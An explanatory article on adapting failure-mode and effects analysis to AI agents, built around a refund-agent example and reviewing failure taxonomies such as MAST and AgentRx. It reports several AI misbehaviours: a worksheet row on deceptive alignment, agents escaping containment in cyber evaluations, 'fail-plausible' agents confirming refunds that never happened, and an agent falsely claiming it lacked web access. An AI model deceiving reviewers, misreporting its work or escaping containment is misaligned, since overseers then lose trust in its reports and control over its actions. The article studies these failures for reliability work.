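# Failure-mode analysis of generative and agentic AI systems, and how it builds reliability awareness

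## What failure-mode analysis is, and what it means to be aware of reliability

Failure-mode analysis is the practice of listing the ways a system can go wrong, identifying the causes and effects of each, and using the list to decide what to repair and what to watch. Engineers developed it for military equipment, spacecraft and cars. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to apply it to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code, and to AI agents, which also take actions.

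The purpose of failure-mode analysis is reliability. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, start from the definition in the international engineering standards, under which a system is reliable if it can do what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated period. For a system that acts without supervision, the requirement has to cover failures too, so the system should do the task consistently and keep the harm within bounds when it fails.

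### A refund agent

A language model on its own is a generative system. Suppose an online shop uses one to draft answers to complaints. If a draft is wrong, an employee can correct it before sending it. Now suppose the shop connects the same model to its order database and payment service and lets it settle complaints without the employee. The model is now an agent, because it works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results.

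A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken. The orchestrator, an ordinary program that runs the loop around the model, sends the model her message, the refund policy and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text containing the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. The orchestrator executes the call and adds the tool's output to the conversation. The model then writes a call to the payment tool that includes the refund amount. After the payment goes through, the model writes a reply to the customer and the orchestrator closes the case. Everything from the complaint to the closed case is one run, and the recorded messages, tool calls and tool outputs are its trace.

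The example resembles a real dispute. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which arose because the airline's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The chatbot only gave bad advice, but an agent with access to the payment service could have moved money based on the same mistake.

### Fault, error and failure

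Reliability engineers distinguish between these words, though they are interchangeable in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in the system, and it can lie dormant for a long time. Suppose the order-lookup tool returns the total for the whole order in a field labelled "amount". The ambiguous label is a fault, but it does no damage as long as customers order one item at a time.

Our customer, however, bought headphones for 80 euros and a carrying case for 40. The model interprets the 120 euros in the "amount" field as the price of the headphones. This wrong value inside the run is an error. It leads to a failure when it reaches the outside world and the shop refunds 120 euros instead of 80. If the orchestrator had compared the refund with the item's price and blocked the payment, the run would have contained an error but no failure.

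A failure mode is a recurring, describable way in which a system fails to do what it is meant to do. "Wrong refund" is a failure mode, and the 120-euro refund paid to this customer is one instance of it. The cause is what produces the failure, here the label and an order with two items. The effect is what results from it, here a loss of 40 euros and accounts that do not balance. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses separate classifications for the types of faults in agent software, their symptoms and their root causes.

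Whether an event is a failure mode or a cause depends on what the analyst is responsible for. For the developer who maintains the lookup step, the misread tool output is the failure mode and the wrong refund is its effect. For the finance department, the wrong refund is the failure mode and the misreading is one of several causes. Both views are correct, but an analysis that mixes them will count the same problem twice.

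### The worksheet, column by column

The best-known form of the method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The United States armed forces set out a procedure for it in 1949. By the early 1960s, NASA's contractors were using variants on programmes including Apollo, and civil aviation got its own published guidance in 1967. Ford adopted the method in the 1970s, after the safety scandal over its Pinto, and hospitals and food manufacturers use it today. An extended version, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), also ranks the failure modes by likelihood and severity.

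The working document is a table with one row for each failure mode. A common textbook example is the row for a rubber sealing ring in an aircraft's brake system. The first columns list the ring and its failure mode, a leak of fluid from one hydraulic channel into another. The next columns give the possible causes, which are a ring that has lost its shape under pressure or a scratch from assembly, and the phase of operation, which is landing. Effects take up three columns because a small fault has larger effects at higher levels of the system. Locally, pressure drops in the main brake hose. One level up, the left wheel does not brake. The aircraft as a whole slows too little, drifts sideways and may hit something.

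The next columns hold the analyst's judgements of how probable the failure is ("occasional") and how severe its worst effect would be ("catastrophic"). The analyst also notes how the failure would be detected, in this case by a low-pressure warning on a cockpit computer. The built-in test runs once a minute, so the fault can stay hidden for about that long, and another column is for this dormancy period. The last columns hold the resulting level of risk, here unacceptable, and the remedy, a second independent hydraulic channel.

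Many industries turn the judgements into a single figure, the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is usually rated from 1 to 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. On the detection scale, a 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect, which is the opposite of what most newcomers expect. Part of a worksheet for the refund agent might look as follows, with all ratings invented for illustration.

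| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | How it comes to light | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | Ambiguous field label | A false figure enters every later step | Monthly accounts, if at all | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Wrong refund | Wrong policy rule, or the wrong customer's order | Money goes to the wrong person or in the wrong amount | A customer complains, or an audit | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
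| Malformed tool call | Missing order number | The tool rejects the call and the run takes longer | Immediate error message | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

The malformed call happens often in this invented shop, and an engineer watching the error logs would see it more than any other failure. It ranks last because it does little harm and is easy to detect. The misread output scores high largely because of its 8 for detection, since a wrong figure in a well-formed sentence looks just like a right one.

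The factors also show what kind of repair would help. A clearer field label makes misreading less frequent, and if the occurrence rating falls from 6 to 2, the RPN drops to 112. Checking each refund against the order record does not make mistakes rarer, but it catches them before the money is sent. If this lowers the detection rating from 7 to 2, the RPN for the wrong refund falls from 189 to 54. A cap on the amount the agent may pay out would lower severity. The team rates the row again after each change.

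### What is wrong with the number

A failure mode rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection has an RPN of 60, and so does one rated 3, 4 and 5. The first might be a rare failure that empties a customer's account, and the second an occasional minor nuisance. A team that prioritizes by RPN would treat them as equally urgent.

Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The product is also less fine-grained than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests, because three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products. Multiplication also magnifies small disagreements between raters. If a colleague rated the wrong refund 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, its score would be 360, and it would overtake the misread output at the top of the table.

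The threshold for action is also a convention. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* follows up every failure mode with an RPN of 100 or more, and describes this as a practical threshold that kept the number of cases manageable. Two medical physicists first scored the modes independently. The team then settled the differences by discussion without analysing them, so readers can't tell from the published scores how far apart the two raters were.

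The car industry has partly abandoned the RPN. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced it in their joint handbook with an "action priority", which analysts look up from the combination of the three ratings instead of multiplying them. The RPN is still used in hospitals and elsewhere, probably because it is easy to compute. It is best used to start a discussion about priorities, alongside the severity ratings themselves.

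### What does not carry over to AI

For hardware there is a more rigorous alternative to the RPN. The criticality of a failure mode is

*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

where *λ* is the failure rate of the part, *t* is the time in operation, *α* is the share of the part's failures that take this form, and *β* is the probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to the effect in question. Engineers can look much of this up. A catalogue from 1991 gives the shares for a relay: 55% of failures are failures to trip, 26% are false trips and 19% are short circuits. If a relay fails twice in a million hours (an invented rate) and a mission lasts a thousand hours, the expected number of failures to trip is 0.55 × 0.000002 × 1,000, or 0.0011. With *β* at 1, that is the criticality.

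Almost none of these terms has a counterpart in the refund agent, which has no parts list. The orchestrator and the tools are ordinary components, but a single network reads the policy, interprets the order record and writes the reply. No catalogue gives the proportions of such a network's failures that are misreadings, inventions or omissions. The analyst has to break the system down by what it does, and the resulting list has no clear stopping point.

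The shop's agent also has no stable failure rate, unlike a relay of a given type, because it changes whenever the supplier updates the model, a manager edits the refund policy or a developer renames a field. Pan and colleagues conclude that after such a change, earlier evidence about reliability cannot be relied on until someone has retested the affected parts.

The *t* is also a problem, because operating time means little for an agent. The denominator might instead be runs, task-hours or tool calls, but as Pan and colleagues point out, almost nobody publishes these figures along with the incidents. Without them, readers can't tell whether twelve wrong refunds came from a hundred runs, which would be alarming, or from a million, which would be unremarkable. Companies that test self-driving cars in California do report mileage together with each disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode.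 In the data that Pan and colleagues reanalysed, the manufacturers rank differently by events per mile than by events alone.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) noted that there was little data on how agents fail in the real world, and that companies with a reputation to protect had little reason to publish any. By September 2026 there was somewhat more evidence, and Pan and colleagues could point to several cyber evaluations in which agents had got past their containment or affected real systems. These accounts are useful for showing that a failure mode exists, but they don't give the number of runs in which it could have occurred, so an analyst can't use them to fill in the occurrence column.

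The most serious difficulty, though, is detection. Older worksheets allow for an instrument that signals "safe" during a malfunction, but only as one possible entry among others. With generated text this is an everyday possibility, because a failed output can look like a good one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 documented incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system, calls such failures "fail-plausible". A cloud server that degrades quietly gives its monitoring too little signal, whereas a fail-plausible agent gives the human reader a false one, such as a polite and complete message confirming a refund that never happened. Because the study covers only one system, it does not show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

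Automated tests can also miss such failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 "silent failures", in which the work passed its tests but did not meet the security requirements. The tasks came from datasets built around security, so the count should not be read as a rate for agents in general. Still, it suggests that having tests is not enough to justify a low detection rating.

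Finally, the classic ground rules of FMEA consider only one failure at a time and assume that every input is normal. The second assumption can't be relied on for the refund agent, because its main input is whatever an annoyed customer types.

### Attempts to apply FMEA to language models

Several groups have applied failure-mode analysis to AI despite these problems, though some have produced only lists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in one row of a failure-mode table, for the training process meant to align a model with human intentions. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, the cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. The example rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. It shows that the format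 can accommodate such a risk, but the ratings are not based on data.

The list by Pan and colleagues is much fuller, with twelve failure modes that include hallucination, brittleness under small changes of wording, tool failure and poisoned memory. For each one, a table gives typical causes, signals for detecting it and engineering controls. The row for unsafe actions fits the refund agent well. Its causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, one of its signals is a mismatch between the action and the scope of the task, and its controls include an independent check on each action and a way to reverse it. But the table has no ratings and no column for effects, and Pan and colleagues report no trial of it. A team can use it to start a worksheet but has to set the priorities itself.

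Where severity ratings do exist, they can rest on little evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of the possible harm, whether it can be reversed, how autonomous the agent was at the time and how easily someone could have noticed. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are illustrative judgements and have not been empirically validated. Using a language model to assign the ratings does not yet solve the problem. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, lists inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection among their main limitations.

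*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can agree on the ratings in a medical setting. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes for clinical summaries written by a language model and adapted the usual three ratings to five-point scales. Over two rounds, reviewers independently assessed 36 hospital discharge summaries, which the open model GPT-OSS 120B had generated from the records of four patients in Geneva. Agreement improved between rounds, reaching a moderate-to-substantial level on which failure modes were present and a good level on severity and detectability. The reviewers also found the method fairly easy to use, with a mean score of 79.2 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire.

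This result suggests that such ratings are not arbitrary, but the evidence is limited because the 36 summaries cover only four patients and will have much in common. The study also compared reviewers only with one another, so it cannot show whether the modes they rated as most severe are the ones that go on to harm patients.

The developers of a system that rewrites heart-ultrasound reports for patients carried out an FMEA before their study. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* lists the three failure modes they anticipated: invented clinical implications, omission of important changes over time, and misinterpreted numbers. In the evaluation, the system wrongly inferred in one report that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker. This error is close to the first failure mode on the list, though one match proves little about the method.

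*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses the method differently, applying FMEA's severity classes to the alarms of a running system so that people see only the alarms that matter. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI. They built 120 sets of synthetic audit documents, put one error into each of 100 sets, and ran an early-stage agent system on them 220 times, including error-free versions for comparison. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage step sent 243 of these to human reviewers and left the rest to automated tracking, which the paper describes as a 43-fold reduction in workload.

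The figure deserves less weight than it first seems to. Of the 243 findings, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden system files as missing documents, which leaves 23. Another 10,057 findings came from a single monitor that reported the same defect in run after run: one stage of the system treated every document as an invoice. Because most of the findings were this one repeated alarm, a large reduction was easy to achieve. The triage used severity alone, since the synthetic setting gave no basis for estimating probability or exposure, and each monitor already had a suggested severity class.

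More tellingly, the monitors' findings looked the same for runs with planted errors as for runs without. A system that misreads every document triggers the same alarms whether or not a document contains a mistake, and no ranking can surface a failure that no monitor has detected. The authors sensibly conclude that a team should repair such structural defects before expecting to detect mistakes in individual tasks.

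### Who is aware of what

A worksheet is useful only if its contents reach a person or system that can act on them. Reliability awareness is knowledge of where a system is likely to fail. Lin and Zhang apply the idea to people and institutions, and propose a score for how well they recognise the risks in an 11-layer failure stack that extends from hardware to the coordination of agents. Research on monitoring and confidence makes it possible to extend the idea to the monitoring system and the model. Software is aware in this sense if it produces a signal that helps distinguish runs that will fail from those that will succeed, which does not imply consciousness.

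An organisation is aware if the people who decide about the system know its failure modes and how serious they are. In the shop, for example, a manager might know that orders with several items are risky and therefore keep the agent's refund limit low. This knowledge is about the system in general, so the manager cannot use it to identify which particular refund is about to go wrong.

That is the job of the monitoring system, the software around the model that checks individual runs. Pan and colleagues recommend that every tool call pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot switch off. They also recommend a second monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of actions, even when each action is ordinary by itself. Such a checkpoint could compare 120 euros with the price of the headphones. But a monitor covers only what someone has built it to check. In the experiment by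 Boston and colleagues, the monitors reported a structural defect in every run but missed the planted errors.

In this restricted sense, the model is aware if its confidence carries information about whether it will succeed. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual success rate. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the refunds to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates correct refunds from incorrect ones. A model that assigns 90% to every refund and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help identify the incorrect ones. With good discrimination, the orchestrator can pass low-confidence cases to an employee. Pan and colleagues count such a handover as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete, even though the task remains undone.

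Awareness in one place does not guarantee it in another. The shop's manager may know that orders with several items can go wrong, but unless someone turns that row of the worksheet into a check, the monitor will let the 120 euros through. If the model also attaches high confidence to the figure, no employee will see the case. Conversely, a model may produce an informative confidence score that the orchestrator discards after every run.

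## Building a taxonomy from the traces of failed runs

An agent has no parts list from which an analyst could derive the rows of a worksheet. The analyst can instead read the traces of failed runs and group the failures into a taxonomy, a defined set of failure categories with rules for assigning failures to them. MAST and AgentRx were both developed this way, using a procedure borrowed from grounded theory. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described grounded theory in 1967 as a method for developing a theory from observations instead of testing one chosen in advance.

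### How reading turns into categories

Suppose the online shop has saved the traces of 200 failed refund runs. The analysts first decide which to read. A random sample would consist mostly of ordinary complaints, so they could use theoretical sampling, which is recommended in grounded theory, and choose each new case for what it might add to the taxonomy. They might look for orders with several items, payments in a foreign currency and customers who changed their minds halfway through.

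The next step is open coding. An analyst reads a trace from the beginning and writes a short description, or code, next to everything that goes wrong. Each code describes the specific error, such as "took order total for item price", "read shipping date as delivery date", or "paid before checking the policy". The analyst does not choose codes from a fixed list at this stage. The analyst also keeps notes, called memos, on why a step looks wrong and what it resembles.

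The analyst then compares each new code with the existing ones. "Took order total for item price" and "read shipping date as delivery date" are similar enough to merge into a category such as "misread tool output", while "paid before checking the policy" belongs in a different category. The merged category needs a definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether overlooking a field altogether counts as misreading.

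The analysts stop when further traces no longer produce new categories, a point that grounded theory calls saturation. Saturation holds only for the kind of traces they have been reading. If every run in the sample involves a single agent, the analysts won't find a category for poor coordination between agents, however many traces they read.

Finally, the team freezes the definitions, uses them to label the remaining traces, and relabels the early ones it coded before the categories settled. Without the freeze, misreadings might seem to double between March and September only because someone widened the definition in June.

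### MAST: 14 ways for a team of agents to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Six experts read 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five open-source frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work.

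Three annotators then tested the draft categories. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled five traces and discussed every disagreement. Between rounds, the team reworded definitions and added, merged or removed modes. Settling the disagreements took about ten hours, not counting the labelling. The resulting taxonomy, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three categories.

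| Category | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes finished work |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent falls back to an earlier state |
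| | Unawareness of termination conditions | The agents carry on because they don't recognise that they should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data instead of asking |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts towards a different goal |
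| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that another agent needs |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete |
| | No or incomplete verification | The system skips all or part of the check on its result |
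| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not properly validate the result |

Two traces illustrate these definitions. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, had to write a word game that picks a random word every day without using a fixed list. Its program used a fixed list, which disobeys the task specification. A mathematics run showed unawareness of termination conditions when one agent correctly explained that the problem did not contain enough information to solve it, and the other kept replying that it should continue.

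The second category covers failures between agents. In one run, an agent for a telephone service did not tell its supervisor what format the username had to have, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues call this information withholding. Another system was asked how much a man had spent at a market. It correctly calculated $4,500, but then worked out how much he had left and gave that as the answer, which is a case of task derailment.

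Verification failures are often simple. An agent had to find a forgotten quiz score from eight known scores and the average of all nine. It divided by ten instead of nine and reported a score of 130, although none of the known scores was above 100. A chess program passed ChatDev's review because the code compiled, without being checked against the rules of chess.

Some of these modes are much more common than others. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, step repetition accounts for 15.7% of all labels and information withholding for 0.85%. Earlier versions give different percentages, so anyone quoting them should name the version.

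### What kappa measures

Two annotators may agree often simply because one answer is nearly always right. If a failure mode is rare, both can write "absent" for almost every trace and agree almost every time, even if they have completely different ideas of what the mode is. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the traces. If they agree on 90% of the cases and would have agreed on 20% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.875. This means they achieved 87.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

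For MAST, the average kappa in the final rounds was 0.88. The traces in those rounds came from the same collection that had produced the categories, so Cemri and colleagues also tested the finished definitions on two frameworks and two sets of tasks that they had not used to develop the taxonomy. Kappa there was 0.79, which is still high and is the better guide to how the taxonomy works on new systems.

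Labelling a large dataset by hand was too slow, so OpenAI's o1 model served as an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' traces. It received each trace with the definitions of the failure modes and some worked examples. It agreed with the human experts on 94% of its decisions, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 74%, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most traces.

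The judge also missed 23% of the modes that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the labels it assigned were ones the experts had not marked. This judge labelled all 1,642 traces in the published dataset, which come from seven frameworks. The test used 21 human-labelled traces, so these error rates are rough.

### AgentRx: one cause per run

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) builds its taxonomy around the error that decided a run's outcome. MAST describes what went wrong in a run but does not single out that error. The AGENTRX researchers collected 170 failed runs in 11 settings. The first 125 came from a simulated retail helpdesk, an agent system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and a general-purpose team of agents that works with websites and files. The other 45 came from earlier research datasets, including MAST's.

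Three annotators coded the runs from the first three settings in two phases. They first marked every error with its step number, a short description and a reason, even if the agent later recovered. They then looked for the critical failure, the first error from which the agent did not recover.

The critical error can come early or late in a failed run. In one run, a web-browsing agent twice failed to retrieve a PDF file. The orchestrating agent noticed and gave the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the PDF but then tried to open it at an address that did not exist. The annotators marked all three errors and chose the last as critical because the agents had worked around the first two. In another run, they marked 22 errors and chose the first as critical. The browsing agent had not found an arrival time, and all the later errors, including repeated attempts to get the information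 by email, followed from that.

The critical failure receives exactly one of nine labels. The examples below are invented and apply the categories to the refund agent.

| Category | Meaning | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skips a required step or adds an unplanned one | It pays without the approval that the policy requires |
| Invention of new information | It relies on something that no input supports, or leaves out relevant information | It cites a warranty that nobody mentioned |
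| Invalid invocation | It makes a malformed tool call | The payment call lacks an order number |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws the wrong conclusion from a result | It takes 120 euros for the price of the headphones |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one | The customer wants a replacement and the agent plans a refund |
| Under-specified user intent | Necessary information is missing | The customer has two orders and doesn't say which she means |
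| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user wants | She asks for a courier to collect the headphones |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or an access restriction blocks the agent | The courier's website demands proof that the visitor is human |
| System failure | A tool or service is unreachable | The payment service is down |

Several of these categories are similar, so Barke and colleagues wrote a checklist of yes/no questions for each. For instance, a failure counts as an invalid invocation only if there is an explicit error message about the form of the request and the main problem is not a lost connection or a login page. The label is an adherence failure if the agent departed from a correct plan, and intent–plan misalignment if the plan was wrong because the agent misunderstood the user.

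To measure agreement, all three annotators independently labelled 30 runs. Kappa is defined for two people, so the team calculated it for each pair and obtained 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. The paper gives the mean as 0.89 rather than 0.90, presumably because of rounding. Annotating a run took 20 to 24 minutes on average, and the whole set took 62.5 hours, which is why Barke and colleagues went on to automate the diagnosis.

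The annotators labelled the 45 runs from earlier datasets only after freezing the categories, so these runs tested whether the taxonomy transfers. Judging by the published percentages, 44 of them fitted one of the nine categories. That is encouraging, but 30 of the 45 fell into just two, adherence failure and misinterpretation of tool output. Three other categories received one run each, and under-specified intent and system failure received none. The check therefore provides a good deal of evidence about two broad categories and very little about the rest. There is also no agreement figure for the transfer runs, because the 30 runs used for kappa all came from the settings that had shaped the taxonomy.

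### Why high agreement is not enough

Kappa measures whether people apply the categories in the same way, which is necessary for counting them, but not whether the categories are complete, distinct and useful. Two analysts could sort the shop's failed runs by day of the week and reach a kappa of 1, and the shop would still not know what to repair.

Part of the agreement also comes from the procedure. The MAST annotators discussed their disagreements and changed the definitions until they agreed, so they were partly working towards a high final score. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a dataset for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, three annotators went further, reviewing and discussing doubtful cases until every final label was unanimous. This is a sensible way to produce clean labels, but it doesn't measure how often people who hadn't taken part in the discussions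 would agree.

People outside the original team seem to find MAST harder to apply consistently. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators practised on examples, then chose the primary category of each failure from only four categories drawn from MAST. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Choosing a primary category is a different task from marking every mode that is present, so the gap between this score and the original team's 0.88 doesn't measure exactly how much agreement was lost. But it suggests that some of the original agreement depended on the many hours the team had spent talking.

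Annotators can also agree on the failures they see but miss others. *MASIF* (2026) examines failures inside multi-agent runs that may not affect the outcome. Two people audited 45 traces that a language model had already labelled and found 21 more failures in 11 of them. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so there may well have been others that neither noticed.

A taxonomy may also lack a category for a failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a list of 65 failure types derived from research papers and from problems reported on the code-sharing platform GitHub. In this comparison, 63% of the GitHub cases had no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers inspected 50 cases individually, they judged that 39 could not be expressed in MAST. The result depends on how the categories are matched, since the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases. The unmatched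 cases also include problems with installing and maintaining software, which a trace of a run would rarely show. Cemri and colleagues never claimed that their list was complete, and their kappa of 0.88 measures agreement between annotators, so it could not reveal missing categories.

A taxonomy can also have the opposite problem and give one failure two names. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found an example in TRAIL, another taxonomy of agent errors. A model skipped a planned search and answered from memory, and the annotation recorded this under both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". Two annotators who always used both labels together would agree perfectly while counting every such failure twice. MAST's three categories overlap only a little, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32, but correlations between individual modes reach 0.63.

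A better test of a category is whether it helps to predict or prevent failed runs. The evidence that MAST's categories do so is limited. Its LLM judge labelled runs of ChatDev and a similar framework, MetaGPT, without knowing whether they had succeeded. Cemri and colleagues conclude that some modes, including unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding, are nearly fatal because they appear almost exclusively in failed runs. But the published percentages are consistent with only 30 runs per framework. If that is right, unawareness of termination conditions occurred in two failed runs of each framework, and information withholding in one. Disobeying the task specification was more common in MetaGPT's successful runs than in its failed ones (33.3% against 16.7%).

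Repairs based on the taxonomy have had modest success. After finding that ChatDev's agents overstepped their roles and checked their work superficially, the team rewrote the role descriptions. The number of programming tasks completed successfully rose from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). A different change, which let the agents repeat their work until a reviewer was satisfied, raised it to 13 (40.6%). The categories helped the team find faults worth repairing, but with so few tasks the size of the benefit is uncertain.

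### One label or several

MAST allows any number of labels per trace, whereas AgentRx allows one, for the critical failure. A single label helps a team decide what to repair first, because every failed run counts once and the shares of the categories add up to 100%. However, the totals then don't show which failures occurred together. In one of MAST's examples, a software-engineering system repeated its steps, restarted its conversation and ended up waiting for a user when it should have been working. Cemri and colleagues gave it three labels, and fixing only one of these problems might not have made the run succeed.

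*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, records every MAST mode present in a failed run and also names a primary one. AgentRx keeps its complete list of errors alongside the critical failure, so an analyst can look for combinations later. For the refund agent, a single label would probably be enough for a monthly report, and the full list would be more useful to the developer changing the software.

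### Symptom, stage or cause

The same event can get different labels depending on whether the categories describe what an observer sees, when in the run it happens, or why it happens. In another of MAST's examples, an agent adding up a shopping bill that included 20 fish entered the number of fish as their price in dollars. The annotators labeled this "no or incomplete verification", since nobody checked the sum. Under the AgentRx checklist it would probably count as invented information, because the problem never gives a price for the fish. A developer working from the first label might add a check, while one working from the second might try to find out why the model made up the number.

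MAST mixes all three principles. "Step repetition" is a symptom, "task verification" is a stage, and "system design" sounds like a cause. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), an overview of qualitative analysis with language models, places MAST among works that summarise patterns in the data without explaining them. That description seems right for most of the modes. Cemri and colleagues point out that information may be missing from a conversation because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the history.

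The label "system design" implies a cause that a trace alone cannot establish. A result that breaks a requirement may be due to the way the agents are organised, a vague request from the user or a weakness in the underlying model, and Cemri and colleagues list all three as possible causes. Their ChatDev experiments support the first, since a new design helped while the model stayed the same. But within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same design. The category therefore includes both failures that a better design can prevent and failures that a better model can prevent.

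AgentRx describes its labels as root causes, but they too describe only the agent's behaviour. The refund agent's 120-euro mistake would be labelled a misinterpretation of tool output, and there is no category for the ambiguous field name that caused it. A team that counted only these labels might try to train the model to read more carefully instead of renaming the field, which would take a minute.

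The direction annotators read a run also affects what they find. AgentRx's annotators read from the start. In *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers programming agents, annotators started at the failed test and traced the error back through the steps that led to it, until they reached a step with no error before it. Two annotators agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. Working backwards keeps attention on errors that contributed to the failure, but it requires a visibly failed test, which the refund shop often won't have.

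Mixing symptoms and causes in a taxonomy becomes a practical problem when researchers apply it to a new kind of agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its codebook drops the mode for disobeying a role and redefines communication breakdowns as failures to carry information from one step to the next. It splits step repetition by cause, according to whether the agent failed to make a new plan or ignored the feedback on the screen. It also adds a separate category, which MAST does not explicitly include, for failures to match an instruction to the right element on the screen.

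### Agents that share no workspace

The systems behind MAST have an orchestrator or a common workspace, and all their agents work for the same user. Agents that work for different parties may now also interact. For example, a customer's personal agent might negotiate the refund with the shop's agent, and neither would be able to see the other's files. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (October 2026) studied such cases in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*. They use "principal" to mean the person or organisation an agent works for. In more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, each agent had its own isolated computer environment with private documents and credentials, and could communicate with the others only through messages.

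The researchers first used software to tag events such as unanswered requests, then applied open coding to the traces until they reached saturation. In a third pass, they compared what agents had claimed with the logs of what they had done. This comparison matters because messages alone can mislead. One agent told its colleagues that it had no web access, and an annotator reading only the conversation would have believed it. Only the agent's built-in browsing tool was blocked, and it never tried the command line, which would have worked.

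The resulting taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting in the principal's interest. The paper gives no kappa for them. It relies on the logs and on human checks of the most important tags. The automatic tagging may have missed failures, a limitation noted in the paper.

Shekkizhar and colleagues compared each mode with its closest match in MAST. Five occur in much the same form in both settings, six take a more acute form, two change their meaning, and seven have no counterpart. They also argue that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset, all MAST modes, no longer apply when each agent has its own context, because they require a shared process.

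The argument is convincing for a conversation reset, at least if this means that the whole team's shared dialogue starts again. It is weaker for the other two modes, because a single agent can also lose track of its own history or repeat its own steps. The adaptation of MAST to computer-use agents keeps both in a modified form. Some agents in the new study also kept asking colleagues for a document after hearing that it was unavailable, which looks very much like step repetition. Shekkizhar and colleagues deliberately left out general weaknesses of language models, so their taxonomy would have no separate category for such behaviour even if it were common. It is safer to say that these two modes become failures of one member rather than of the team.

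The modes without a counterpart are easier to accept. In a legal task, an agent wrote that an expert's report had "not been provided", although another agent listed in its directory held the report. The first agent had not contacted anyone and the two exchanged no messages, so there was no input to ignore and no conversation to reset. *Ask Your Advisor* similarly points out that several of MAST's inter-agent modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a low count may mean that the agents cooperated well or that they didn't cooperate at all.

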